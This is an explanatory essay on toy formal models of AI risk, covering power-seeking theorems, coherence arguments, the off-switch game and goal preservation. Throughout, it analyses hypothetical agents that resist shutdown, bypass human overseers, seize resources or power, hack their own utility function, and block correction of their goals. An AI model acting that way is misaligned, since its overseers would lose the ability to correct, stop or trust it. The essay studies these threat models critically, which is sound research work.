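# The assumptions that toy models of AI risk share, and what the models' agreement is worth

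## What the models are and what they assume

A toy model is a deliberately simple formal model that researchers build to show how a result can arise, not to predict a particular system in detail. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous rest on toy models. Typically, researchers put an agent with a goal into a small invented world and prove that it will, for instance, resist shutdown or gather resources nobody told it to gather.

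Researchers usually defend toy models by comparing them to game theory. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) likens its model, in which a robot can disable its own off switch, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract case that stands in for many messier ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) points out that economists learn from infinitely repeated games although no real game repeats forever. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more practical reason, which is that a risk stated in clear mathematical terms is easier to take seriously or dismiss.

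Every such model contains idealisations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows or suspects to be false of the real system but adopts to keep the mathematics manageable. Whether a false assumption is a problem depends on how the conclusion uses it. Some idealisations only shorten the algebra, and a longer proof would reach the same conclusion without them, but others are necessary for the conclusion. The off-switch game assumes that the human's decision is evidence about what she wants, which is why the robot lets her decide. If a coin toss replaced her decision, the robot would have no reason to wait, so the result depends on this assumption. The worked examples also use a bell curve to describe the robot's beliefs, but only for convenience, since the main theorem holds for other distributions too. Telling the two kinds of idealisation apart usually requires removing the assumption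 and redoing the proof.

### A lobby, a door and four endings

One small example is enough to define the vocabulary. An agent starts in a lobby and has two actions. It can accept shutdown, or it can go through a door into a room with three exits, which lead to places A, B and C. Shutdown, A, B and C are end states: once the agent is in one of them it stays there, whatever it does. (The maps that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use for illustration are of this sort, only slightly larger.)

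The lobby, the room and the four endings form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and the agent's action, so an agent in the room has the same three exits however long it waited in the lobby.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation. Here the agent has a choice in only two states, with two options in the lobby and three in the room, so there are six policies if it never randomises. Some are odd, such as "accept shutdown, but take exit A if you are ever in the room".

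A *reward function* gives a number to each state. Let the lobby and the room be worth 0, shutdown 0.6, A 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4. The agent collects the reward of whatever state it is in at each time step, and the standard score for a policy is the sum of these rewards, with each step's reward shrunk by a further factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Accepting shutdown gives a reward of 0.6 per step from the first step onwards, for a discounted total of $0.6\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Going through the door to B gives 0.9 per step but starts one step later, for a total of $0.9\,\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. Going through the door gives the higher total when $0.9\gamma > 0.6$, or $\gamma > 2/3$. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy scores higher on the agent's objective. In the same world with the same rewards, the optimal policy is therefore to go through the door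 for a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and to accept shutdown for an impatient one with $\gamma = 0.5$.

A *utility function* is simpler. It gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and nothing accumulates over time. In the example, the outcomes are the four endings, and their utilities are the same four numbers. If exit B is unreliable, leading to B with probability 0.7 and to C otherwise, the *expected utility* of taking it is the probability-weighted average, $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. This is still higher than the 0.6 for shutdown. If the exit leads to B with probability only 0.3, the average falls to 0.55 and shutdown becomes the better choice. An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

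The numbers so far were known, but arguments about AI risk mostly concern agents whose goals nobody knows in advance. The lobby example also shows the basic step in these arguments. If the exits always work again, and the rewards of the four endings are independent random draws from one continuous distribution, each ending is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four endings are behind the door, so for a very patient agent the door is optimal with probability 3/4. With ninety-nine exits instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

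The number of exits is a harmless idealisation, because changing it alters the strength of the result but not its direction. The direction can change, however, if the four rewards are not all drawn from the same distribution. If training reliably gave shutdown the highest reward, the patient agent would never use the door, however many exits there were behind it.

### From drives to theorems

The idea is older than the formal models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would by default have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources. For example, a machine built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if somebody destroys it or gives it a different goal.

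In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into what he named the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis says that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. The second follows from the first only if agents reliably do whatever serves their goals, and most of the assumptions in the later models are attempts to specify such an agent.

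Many people were unconvinced, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) lists some of their replies. One critic held that cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly every goal, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Another thought resources so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Others objected that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that you can predict that a far stronger chess program will win without being able to predict its next move. They built a model because the verbal arguments on both sides made it hard to identify the premise in dispute. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the result as a workshop poster.

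Others soon followed. The off-switch game dealt with shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that, in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, where *power* means the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes, not control over people. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, is about systems that acquire an objective of their own in training. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is about objectives that leave out some of what people value. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, is about agents that take control of their own reward signal. Tarsney restated the argument that agents would tend to seek power in decision-theoretic terms. Marklund and colleagues derived conditions under which a capable agent with almost any fixed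 objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe.

The literature now has collective names. Thorstad sceptically examines one branch of it as a group of "power-seeking theorems" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Fourie (2025) describes a "standard model" of instrumental goals, running from Omohundro and Bostrom through the technical work, in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*.

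### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each with a state. At every time step, the agent chooses one action per region. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility function scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest total.

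An agent may take resources from a region even if nothing that happens there affects its score. Whether it does depends partly on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources up front but returns them all and yields some extra, as solar panels produce more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch exists in the region and is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources there, though others might not. A stronger theorem adds the condition that the resources make possible some plan for the other regions that beats anything the agent could do without them. In that case, *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region. A further theorem shows that this holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by disturbing the region.

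Their worked case, the Bit Universe, has regions made of $m$ bits each. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent may burn one ordered bit per region, which turns it into an X for good and yields a unit of energy, and it may spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Give region $h$ a weight of zero. If the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in $h$, or all but one. The proof is a swap. If two bits in $h$ were left unburned while a 0 remained somewhere else, the agent could burn one of them, use the energy to flip that 0, and score higher, so the plan was not optimal after all. (A similar swap covers the case where no zeros remain.)

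Even if $h$ has a positive weight, the agent turns as many of the region's bits as it can into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most a single 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in $h$ and have their own preferences about its bits. An agent that cares about the region in its own way is not much better for those people than one that does not care about it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that their theorems are mathematically easy and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro persuasive. That criticism has some force, since the conclusion nearly follows from assuming a perfect maximiser and resources that are useful and easy to acquire. But the theorems make the disagreement more specific. Anyone who expects a powerful system to ignore humanity now has to hold that stripping the human region would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen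 and Soares think this implausible on a planet where a square metre of land gets around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day. The argument from abundance fails inside the model for a related reason, because plentiful energy elsewhere does not make the energy here worthless. The agent also trades with humans only while trade gains it more than taking their resources would.

The model uses finite sets to avoid technical trouble with infinitely many strategies. Its sharp borders between regions are unphysical, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, but they give a clear meaning to "indifferent to this part of the world". The assumption of perfect maximisation matters more, because the theorems describe only optimal plans and place no limit on how a slightly suboptimal plan treats the region. They concede that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment and that their model doesn't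 show when a bounded system would start to behave this way. They are still confident that a powerful enough approximate maximiser would strip the region of resources if it could work out how, which may well be right, but the theorems don't prove it. The model also places the agent outside its world, so representing the agent's death requires a special rule under which certain states take away its actions. Self-preservation, the most familiar of Omohundro's drives, therefore fits into the model only awkwardly.

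### Five assumptions

Most of the models in this literature make some or all of the following assumptions.

- The agent is a coherent expected-utility maximiser, so a single utility function accounts for all of its choices.
- Its objective is fixed: neither the agent nor anybody else revises it once the model is running.
- It behaves optimally, or so nearly optimally that the difference does not matter to the proof.
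- The world is an MDP, with a definite set of states and no memory beyond the present one.
- Goals are separate, interchangeable parts, so that a modeller can take one utility function out and put another in without changing the agent's abilities or its world.

The 3/4 figure for the lobby used all five assumptions. The last is the easiest to overlook, but "most goals" has no clear meaning without it, because counting goals requires keeping everything else fixed while the goal varies.

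The table shows how five of the models treat these assumptions. "Relaxed" means the model weakens the assumption, and "no" means it uses something else instead.

| Model | Expected utility | Fixed objective | Optimal behaviour | MDP | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Yes, though no chance events occur | Yes | Yes | Partly: states change step by step, but only the final state has value | Yes: the utility function is a free parameter |
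| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes | Relaxed: the robot is uncertain of the human's utility and learns from her choice | Yes for the robot; relaxed for the human, who may err | No: a two-player game with one round | Partly: payoffs vary freely, but the robot's goal is whatever the human's is |
| Turner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes; relaxed in an appendix | Yes | Yes: reward functions vary over a fixed world |
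| Tarsney | Yes | Yes: the agent is certain its utilities will not change | Yes | No: finite decision trees | Yes: a randomly generated utility function |
| Marklund and colleagues | Yes, applied to a proxy for the true reward | Yes: set before the agent learns about its world | Yes for the catastrophe results; relaxed in a theorem on limited capability | No: each policy gives a probability distribution over outcomes | Yes: a random reward function over outcomes |

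The MDP column varies most. Only Turner and colleagues use a full MDP, with rewards that add up over time. Tarsney criticises the earlier power-seeking theorems as a group for assuming an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. That fits Turner and colleagues' agent, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent values only the final state. A "no" in this column does not imply a more realistic world. Marklund and colleagues' model has no states between the choice of a policy and its outcome, and the off-switch game ends after one exchange. Tarsney's decision trees do allow more than an MDP in one respect, since the agent's options at a given point may depend on the whole path that led there.

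Of the five models, only the off-switch game relaxes the assumption that the objective is fixed. It is also the only one whose main result is reassuring, since the robot ends up with a reason to leave its off switch alone. Marklund and colleagues call continually updating the objective a promising remedy but leave it to future work.

All five models in the table assume that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney, whose framework is the most general, calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and keeps it because expected utility is the field's standard account of instrumental rationality. He also doubts the usual argument for it, that any sufficiently optimised agent must come to look like an expected-utility maximiser because other agents expose themselves to sure losses.

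## Agents that maximise expected utility

Tarsney doubts the usual argument for expected-utility maximisation, which researchers call a *coherence argument*. It starts from the claim that an agent with conflicting preferences will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the agent works or what it wants.

### Charging an agent for going in a circle

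Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explains the idea with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). Somebody who prefers mushroom to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom has *cyclic* preferences. No set of scores can match them, because mushroom would need a higher score than itself.

The cycle can also cost the agent money. Suppose the agent has a mushroom slice and a dollar, and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. A trader offers to swap the mushroom slice for pineapple, then the pineapple for onion, then the onion for mushroom, charging one cent each time. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with a mushroom slice again and 97 cents. Its preferences haven't changed, so it accepts the same offers again, and after 33 rounds it has a mushroom slice and one cent.

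Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The agent has followed a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing every offer would have left it with the same slice and 99 cents more. The problem disappears if we reverse one preference, so that the agent prefers onion to mushroom. Scores of 3 for onion, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom then fit all its choices. The trader can earn at most two cents, and the agent gets a slice it likes better in return.

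The rest of the argument is that training and selection should remove cyclic patterns over time. A training process that scores a system on its results will give an agent that loses money through such a pattern a lower score than an otherwise identical agent that keeps its money. Even with no trader to exploit it, a delivery robot that drives from one depot to a second, to a third and back again wastes fuel. Developers also keep the systems that perform well and discard the others.

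The pressure to avoid cyclic preferences is real but easy to overestimate. Suppose the three members of a company board rank three plans as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is the same kind of cycle as in the pizza example. Companies face fierce competition and their boards still vote by majority, presumably because rivals can rarely exploit the cycle or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk. Anyone who wants to exploit a board or an AI system also has easier methods, such as lying to it. Pressure to perform well therefore removes the cycles that cause losses in practice, but it may leave many others in place.

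### Four axioms and a missing theorem

An agent without cycles is still a long way from an expected-utility maximiser. The standard result here is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences over *lotteries*, or sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Somebody can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
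- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same Z either way. The same holds for any other split.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

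In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite for the coherence argument. The argument needs a theorem showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, and Thornley found none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems derive a utility function from axioms and are not about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences, and Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

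There are money pumps for axioms other than transitivity, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022. However, Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The case for continuity has another weakness. An agent that violates it may pay a cent to avoid a one-in-ten risk of some outcome, and the same cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That behaviour is strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

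In the comments under Thornley's post, a reader objected that coherence theorems do exist and supplied a small one. It concerns an agent that can say how much it would pay to switch between any two possible worlds. Suppose the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3. If nobody can make money by leading it round a loop, it must demand compensation for moving from 3 back to 1, since otherwise its payments around the loop would add up to more than zero. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles. As the reader acknowledged, an agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out an assumption. This hardly matters for the toy models, because completeness needs a separate argument either way.

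### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes this *preferential gap* from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first if you add a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when you add a dollar to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so it needs an argument, even though an agent offered two things has to take one.

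A money pump can also exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, and the agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It now has the egg back but has lost the dollar. But the pump only works if the agent happens to accept both offers. In the pizza example, the agent preferred every swap it made, while here it could have refused either offer without acting against its preferences.

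Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never forces it to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can work out what it would do later. If the agent lacks that knowledge or foresight, a loss doesn't show that its preferences are defective.

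The rule's drawback is that the agent's choices now depend on its past. Offered the album or the egg alone, it might take either, but if it once turned down the egg with the dollar, it will take the album. An expected-utility maximiser, as Tarsney describes it, ranks its options without regard to its past choices. Defenders of the standard model can reasonably say that a history-dependent agent is more complicated and that training may favour the simpler kind. They can also say that, after the first trade, the agent acts exactly like one that prefers the album. But both are claims about which agents training will produce, and a money pump can't establish either.

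Gaps make a large difference to the toy models. If the agent in the lobby has a gap between shutdown and each of the endings behind the door, it has no reason to go through the door. Adding ninety-six more exits doesn't give it a reason if there is also a gap between shutdown and each ending they lead to. The proof worked by finding the ending with the highest number, but this agent has no single scale for ranking all the endings. Thornley has shown that advanced systems could have such gaps and still avoid exploitation, but not that they will have them.

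### A utility function for every history

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that even if a coherence theorem were available, it would predict nothing about behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why this is so. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else.

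The pizza agent's trades can be defended in the same way. Perhaps it most values the whole sequence of having mushroom, pineapple, onion and then mushroom again, and ending up three cents poorer. If so, it got what it wanted and is no worse off. The money pump works only if the agent cares about which slice and how much money it ends up with, and not about how it got there. The coherence argument needs this as a separate assumption.

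A variation on the lobby shows that the tendency to avoid shutdown depends on what the random utilities are assigned to. Suppose that at the second step the agent presses one of three buttons, wherever it is. In the room the buttons open the exits to A, B and C, and after shutdown they do nothing. If the random utilities are assigned only to the endings, the door is best with probability 3/4, as before. If they are assigned to whole histories, including which button the agent pressed, three histories begin with the door and three with shutdown, so the door is best with probability 1/2. The agent maximises utility perfectly in both cases, but it tends to avoid shutdown only in the first.

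Almost nobody disputes the logic of this objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and replies that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they do not rule out. An agent that wants to trade in circles breaks no axiom, but it would still be surprising if training produced one.

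The most useful reply is to specify what the agent cares about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this in a deterministic MDP by assigning value only to the state of the world at a final time. This restriction gives waste a definite meaning. It is also plausible for many systems, because developers who train on finished tasks reward results and mostly ignore how the system achieves them. But developers can reward the method too, for instance by penalising a trading program for illegal trades even when these make a profit. The reply therefore depends on how people train AI systems, although the coherence argument was supposed to work without that information.

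### From useful to pursued

Even an agent that cares about outcomes need not seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. *Goal Realization* is about what is useful for many final goals, and *Goal Pursuit* is about what many intelligent agents are likely to pursue. Many writers argue for Goal Realization and then rely on Goal Pursuit.

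Expected-utility maximisation is the usual link between power being useful to an agent and the agent seeking it. Suppose an agent has one goal, worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise, and that seizing power raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. An expected-utility maximiser seizes power because 0.9 is greater than 0.5. If the agent doesn't choose by expected utility, the two probabilities alone don't determine what it will do. It could have a preferential gap between a better chance of success and leaving people in charge, in which case raising the chance from 0.9 to 0.95 might still not make it prefer seizing power. Thorstad mentions that the inference from power being useful to agents seeking it often assumes expected-utility maximisers, but he pursues another objection.

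His objection is that agents have several goals. He writes that money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals can still maximise expected utility. If the agent above also has a penalty of 0.6 for disempowering people, seizing power is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the agent leaves power alone. Goal Realization is still true, but Goal Pursuit fails. The link between them therefore requires both an agent that maximises expected utility and a utility function in which nothing outweighs the gain from seizing power.

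Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. He describes two ways an AI system's goals could be bad enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives human disempowerment much too small a penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 instead of 0.6, seizing power is worth 0.8, which is more than holding back is worth. In *rapid swamping*, the penalty may be reasonable, but the agent can gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs it. If success is worth 10 and the penalty remains 0.6, seizing power is worth 8.4 and holding back is worth 5.

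Whether training would produce either kind of agent is an empirical question. Thorstad accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, and that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal from the right reward. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. He doubts that such failures become as severe as the argument requires, and he reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence by his own standard, because he distinguishes what an agent understands from what it pursues, and a good answer in conversation mainly shows understanding. His complaint about the burden of proof is fairer, because the theorems assume a utility function without a large enough penalty, and somebody has to explain why real systems would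 have such a function.

### The off-switch game in numbers

The same assumption also lies behind the reassuring result of the off-switch game, in which the robot shares the human's goal but is unsure what it is. The robot can carry out an action at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. Say the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

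$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2,$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always knows what is good for her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer as the difference between deferring and the better of its other two options:

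$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Here $U$ is the value of the action to the human and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows it. In the example $\Delta$ is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the expected loss she prevents. They prove that with a perfectly rational human $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. The free information here is the human's decision, because the robot learns from it whether the action is good.

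The robot's uncertainty affects its behaviour only if it can learn more about what she wants. Otherwise, it could replace its two possible values with their average of 2 and behave exactly as if it were certain.

Now let her make mistakes. With probability $e$ she does the opposite of what is good for her, whichever value the action has. She then allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

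$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e.$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. The threshold gets lower as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | The robot defers if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e < 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | e < 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | e < 0.01 |

In each row, the robot defers when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and it loses unless the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same result for the general case. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its objective, which is to drive safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so an off switch that the toddler could press would be a mistake.

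That conclusion is sensible for toddlers but uncomfortable for other people, because a very capable system may come to regard all humans as poor judges, and it may be wrong about that or about its own reliability. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to its action being good when 0.6 would be accurate, it will bypass a human who errs one time in ten, although deferring to her would be worth 5 and acting is worth only 2.

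The kind of mistake also matters. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own version, the human errs more often when less is at stake, and she allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where the $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a higher $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 5$, she makes the wrong decision about 12% of the time when the action is worth plus or minus 10, and about 45% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 1. A robot with the same 0.6 confidence would therefore ask her about the important action and go ahead with the trivial one. Many people would want exactly that from an assistant. The pattern reverses, however, if people judge worst in unfamiliar emergencies, where the stakes are highest.

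Wängberg and colleagues later changed the model of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their version, nature moves first and determines the value of the action, whether the robot is uncertain and whether the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon criticise this model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) because its irrational human minimises her own utility, which real people don't do. If she is that kind of human with probability $e$ and rational otherwise, though, the arithmetic is the same as in the example above.

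All these results, like the alarming ones, depend on the robot maximising expected utility. A robot with a preferential gap between acting and deferring might do either, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that it leaves the switch alone. Rejecting the coherence argument therefore removes one of the better-known reasons for hope as well as some of the reasons for worry.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

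The perfect human in the game knows exactly what the action is worth. Suppose instead that each side has only part of the information. A robot wants to delete an old archive. It knows whether a second copy exists, and the human knows whether she still needs the files. The four cases are equally likely, and deleting the archive has these values for her:

| | She doesn't need the files | She needs the files |
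|---|---|---|
| A second copy exists | +10 | +4 |
| No second copy exists | +10 | −10 |

If the robot always asks, a human who doesn't need the files says yes and gains 10. A human who does need them would get −3 on average from saying yes (the average of 4 and −10), so she says no and gets 0. Overall, always asking is worth 5.

The robot can do better by deleting the archive without asking when a second copy exists, and asking only when there is none. Deleting in the first case is worth 7 on average. In the second case, the human can infer from the request that there is no copy, so she says yes only if she doesn't need the files, which is worth 5 on average. The two cases are equally likely, so the plan is worth 6. The human makes no errors of reasoning and the robot wants exactly what she wants, but under the best joint plan the robot bypasses her half the time.

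The problem disappears if the robot can tell her about the copy before she answers. She then makes the right choice in all four cases, and always asking is also worth 6. So the robot has a reason to bypass her only because their communication is limited to a request and a yes or no. A real off switch allows little more than that, and a very capable system may know many things that it can't explain in the time available. Better communication removes the incentive only if she can also trust what the robot tells her.

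### A human who cannot compare

Gaps in the human's preferences also cause trouble, even if the robot's preferences have no gaps. Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the game so that the robot learns what the human wants from choices she has made between alternatives. Developers train language models in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers is better, and people usually have to choose one. Someone who has to choose between two options she finds incomparable may choose the first today and the second tomorrow, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will then take her to be irrational or error-prone.

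In the worked example, someone who picks at random between two things she can't compare looks like someone who errs half the time. That error rate is above the threshold of 0.4, so the robot would stop asking her in just the cases where her values are hardest to put on one scale. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the model of the human has to give up completeness, so that she can report that she can't compare two options.

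They also prove that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. Many machine-learning systems predict a single number instead. A system that stored only the average of 2 for the action above would have discarded the possibility of −10, so it would have no reason to ask her.

Their last result concerns shutdown and drops the continuity assumption. It builds on Thornley's finding that a robot with a preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button will try to prevent or cause the press, and that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. A penalty for disobedience doesn't solve this, because an expected-utility maximiser will still evade shutdown if the penalty is 1,000 and finishing the task is worth 1,500. Benavoli and colleagues instead give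 the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, similar to how words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. The robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no task is valuable enough to justify evading shutdown.

Lexical priority has a known problem when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that applies the rule strictly must prefer a plan with a one-in-a-trillion lower risk of disobedience, however badly that plan does the task. Almost any two plans differ slightly in this risk, so the task might never affect the robot's choice. A designer can tell the robot to ignore differences below some small threshold, but the robot could then accept one tiny extra risk after another until disobedience was likely.

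## Objectives that never change

Most toy models assume a fixed objective, which rules out correcting a faulty robot by changing its goal instead of switching it off. Researchers rely on this assumption in two kinds of argument. In the goal-preservation argument, an agent keeps its goal because it judges any change by the goal it has now. In models of proxy objectives, a designer writes down an approximation of what she wants, and a capable agent optimises that approximation permanently.

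### Why an agent might protect its goal

Suppose an engineer wants to turn Omohundro's paperclip machine into a staple maker. The machine would value staples after the change, but it has to decide whether to allow the change while it still values only paperclips, so it has a reason to stop the engineer.

The argument assumes that the machine predicts how its later self will act on the new goal, and that it evaluates that future by the old goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent fails to do one of these things. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step.

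Their example is a chess program that earns reward for winning and finds a bug in its text interface. With the right command, it can set its own utility to the maximum forever. Suppose, for illustration, that the program averages 0.5 per step while it plays properly, its discount factor is 0.9, and it can send the command along with an ordinary move. After the command, it has no reason to play well and earns nothing more from chess.

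| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future moves from | Playing on | Sending the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its later self | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its later self | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command because every position will then look perfect to it. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the command will affect its play, so it is indifferent to sending it and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason not to change its utility function.

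Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. They show that every optimal policy for the realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed only that some optimal policy makes no changes. The proof doesn't require an MDP, because the agent's beliefs and choices can depend on its whole history. They call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they designed it to pursue its original goal. The more informative finding is that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make an agent protect its goal. They warn that developers who use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, could easily build hedonistic agents.

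The theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues add, without modelling it, that a realistic agent will also resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. This is plausible, but resisting can lose an agent more than it saves. The chess program loses 4.5 if it accepts the change, so it would accept if it would lose more than that by blocking the engineer. A program that optimized only for the current step would get 0.5 either way and would have no reason to resist.

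Goal preservation is good if the designer got the goal right. But if she planned to improve the goal over time by letting experience overwrite the utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to switch that learning off. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem because learning changes only its beliefs, not its goal.

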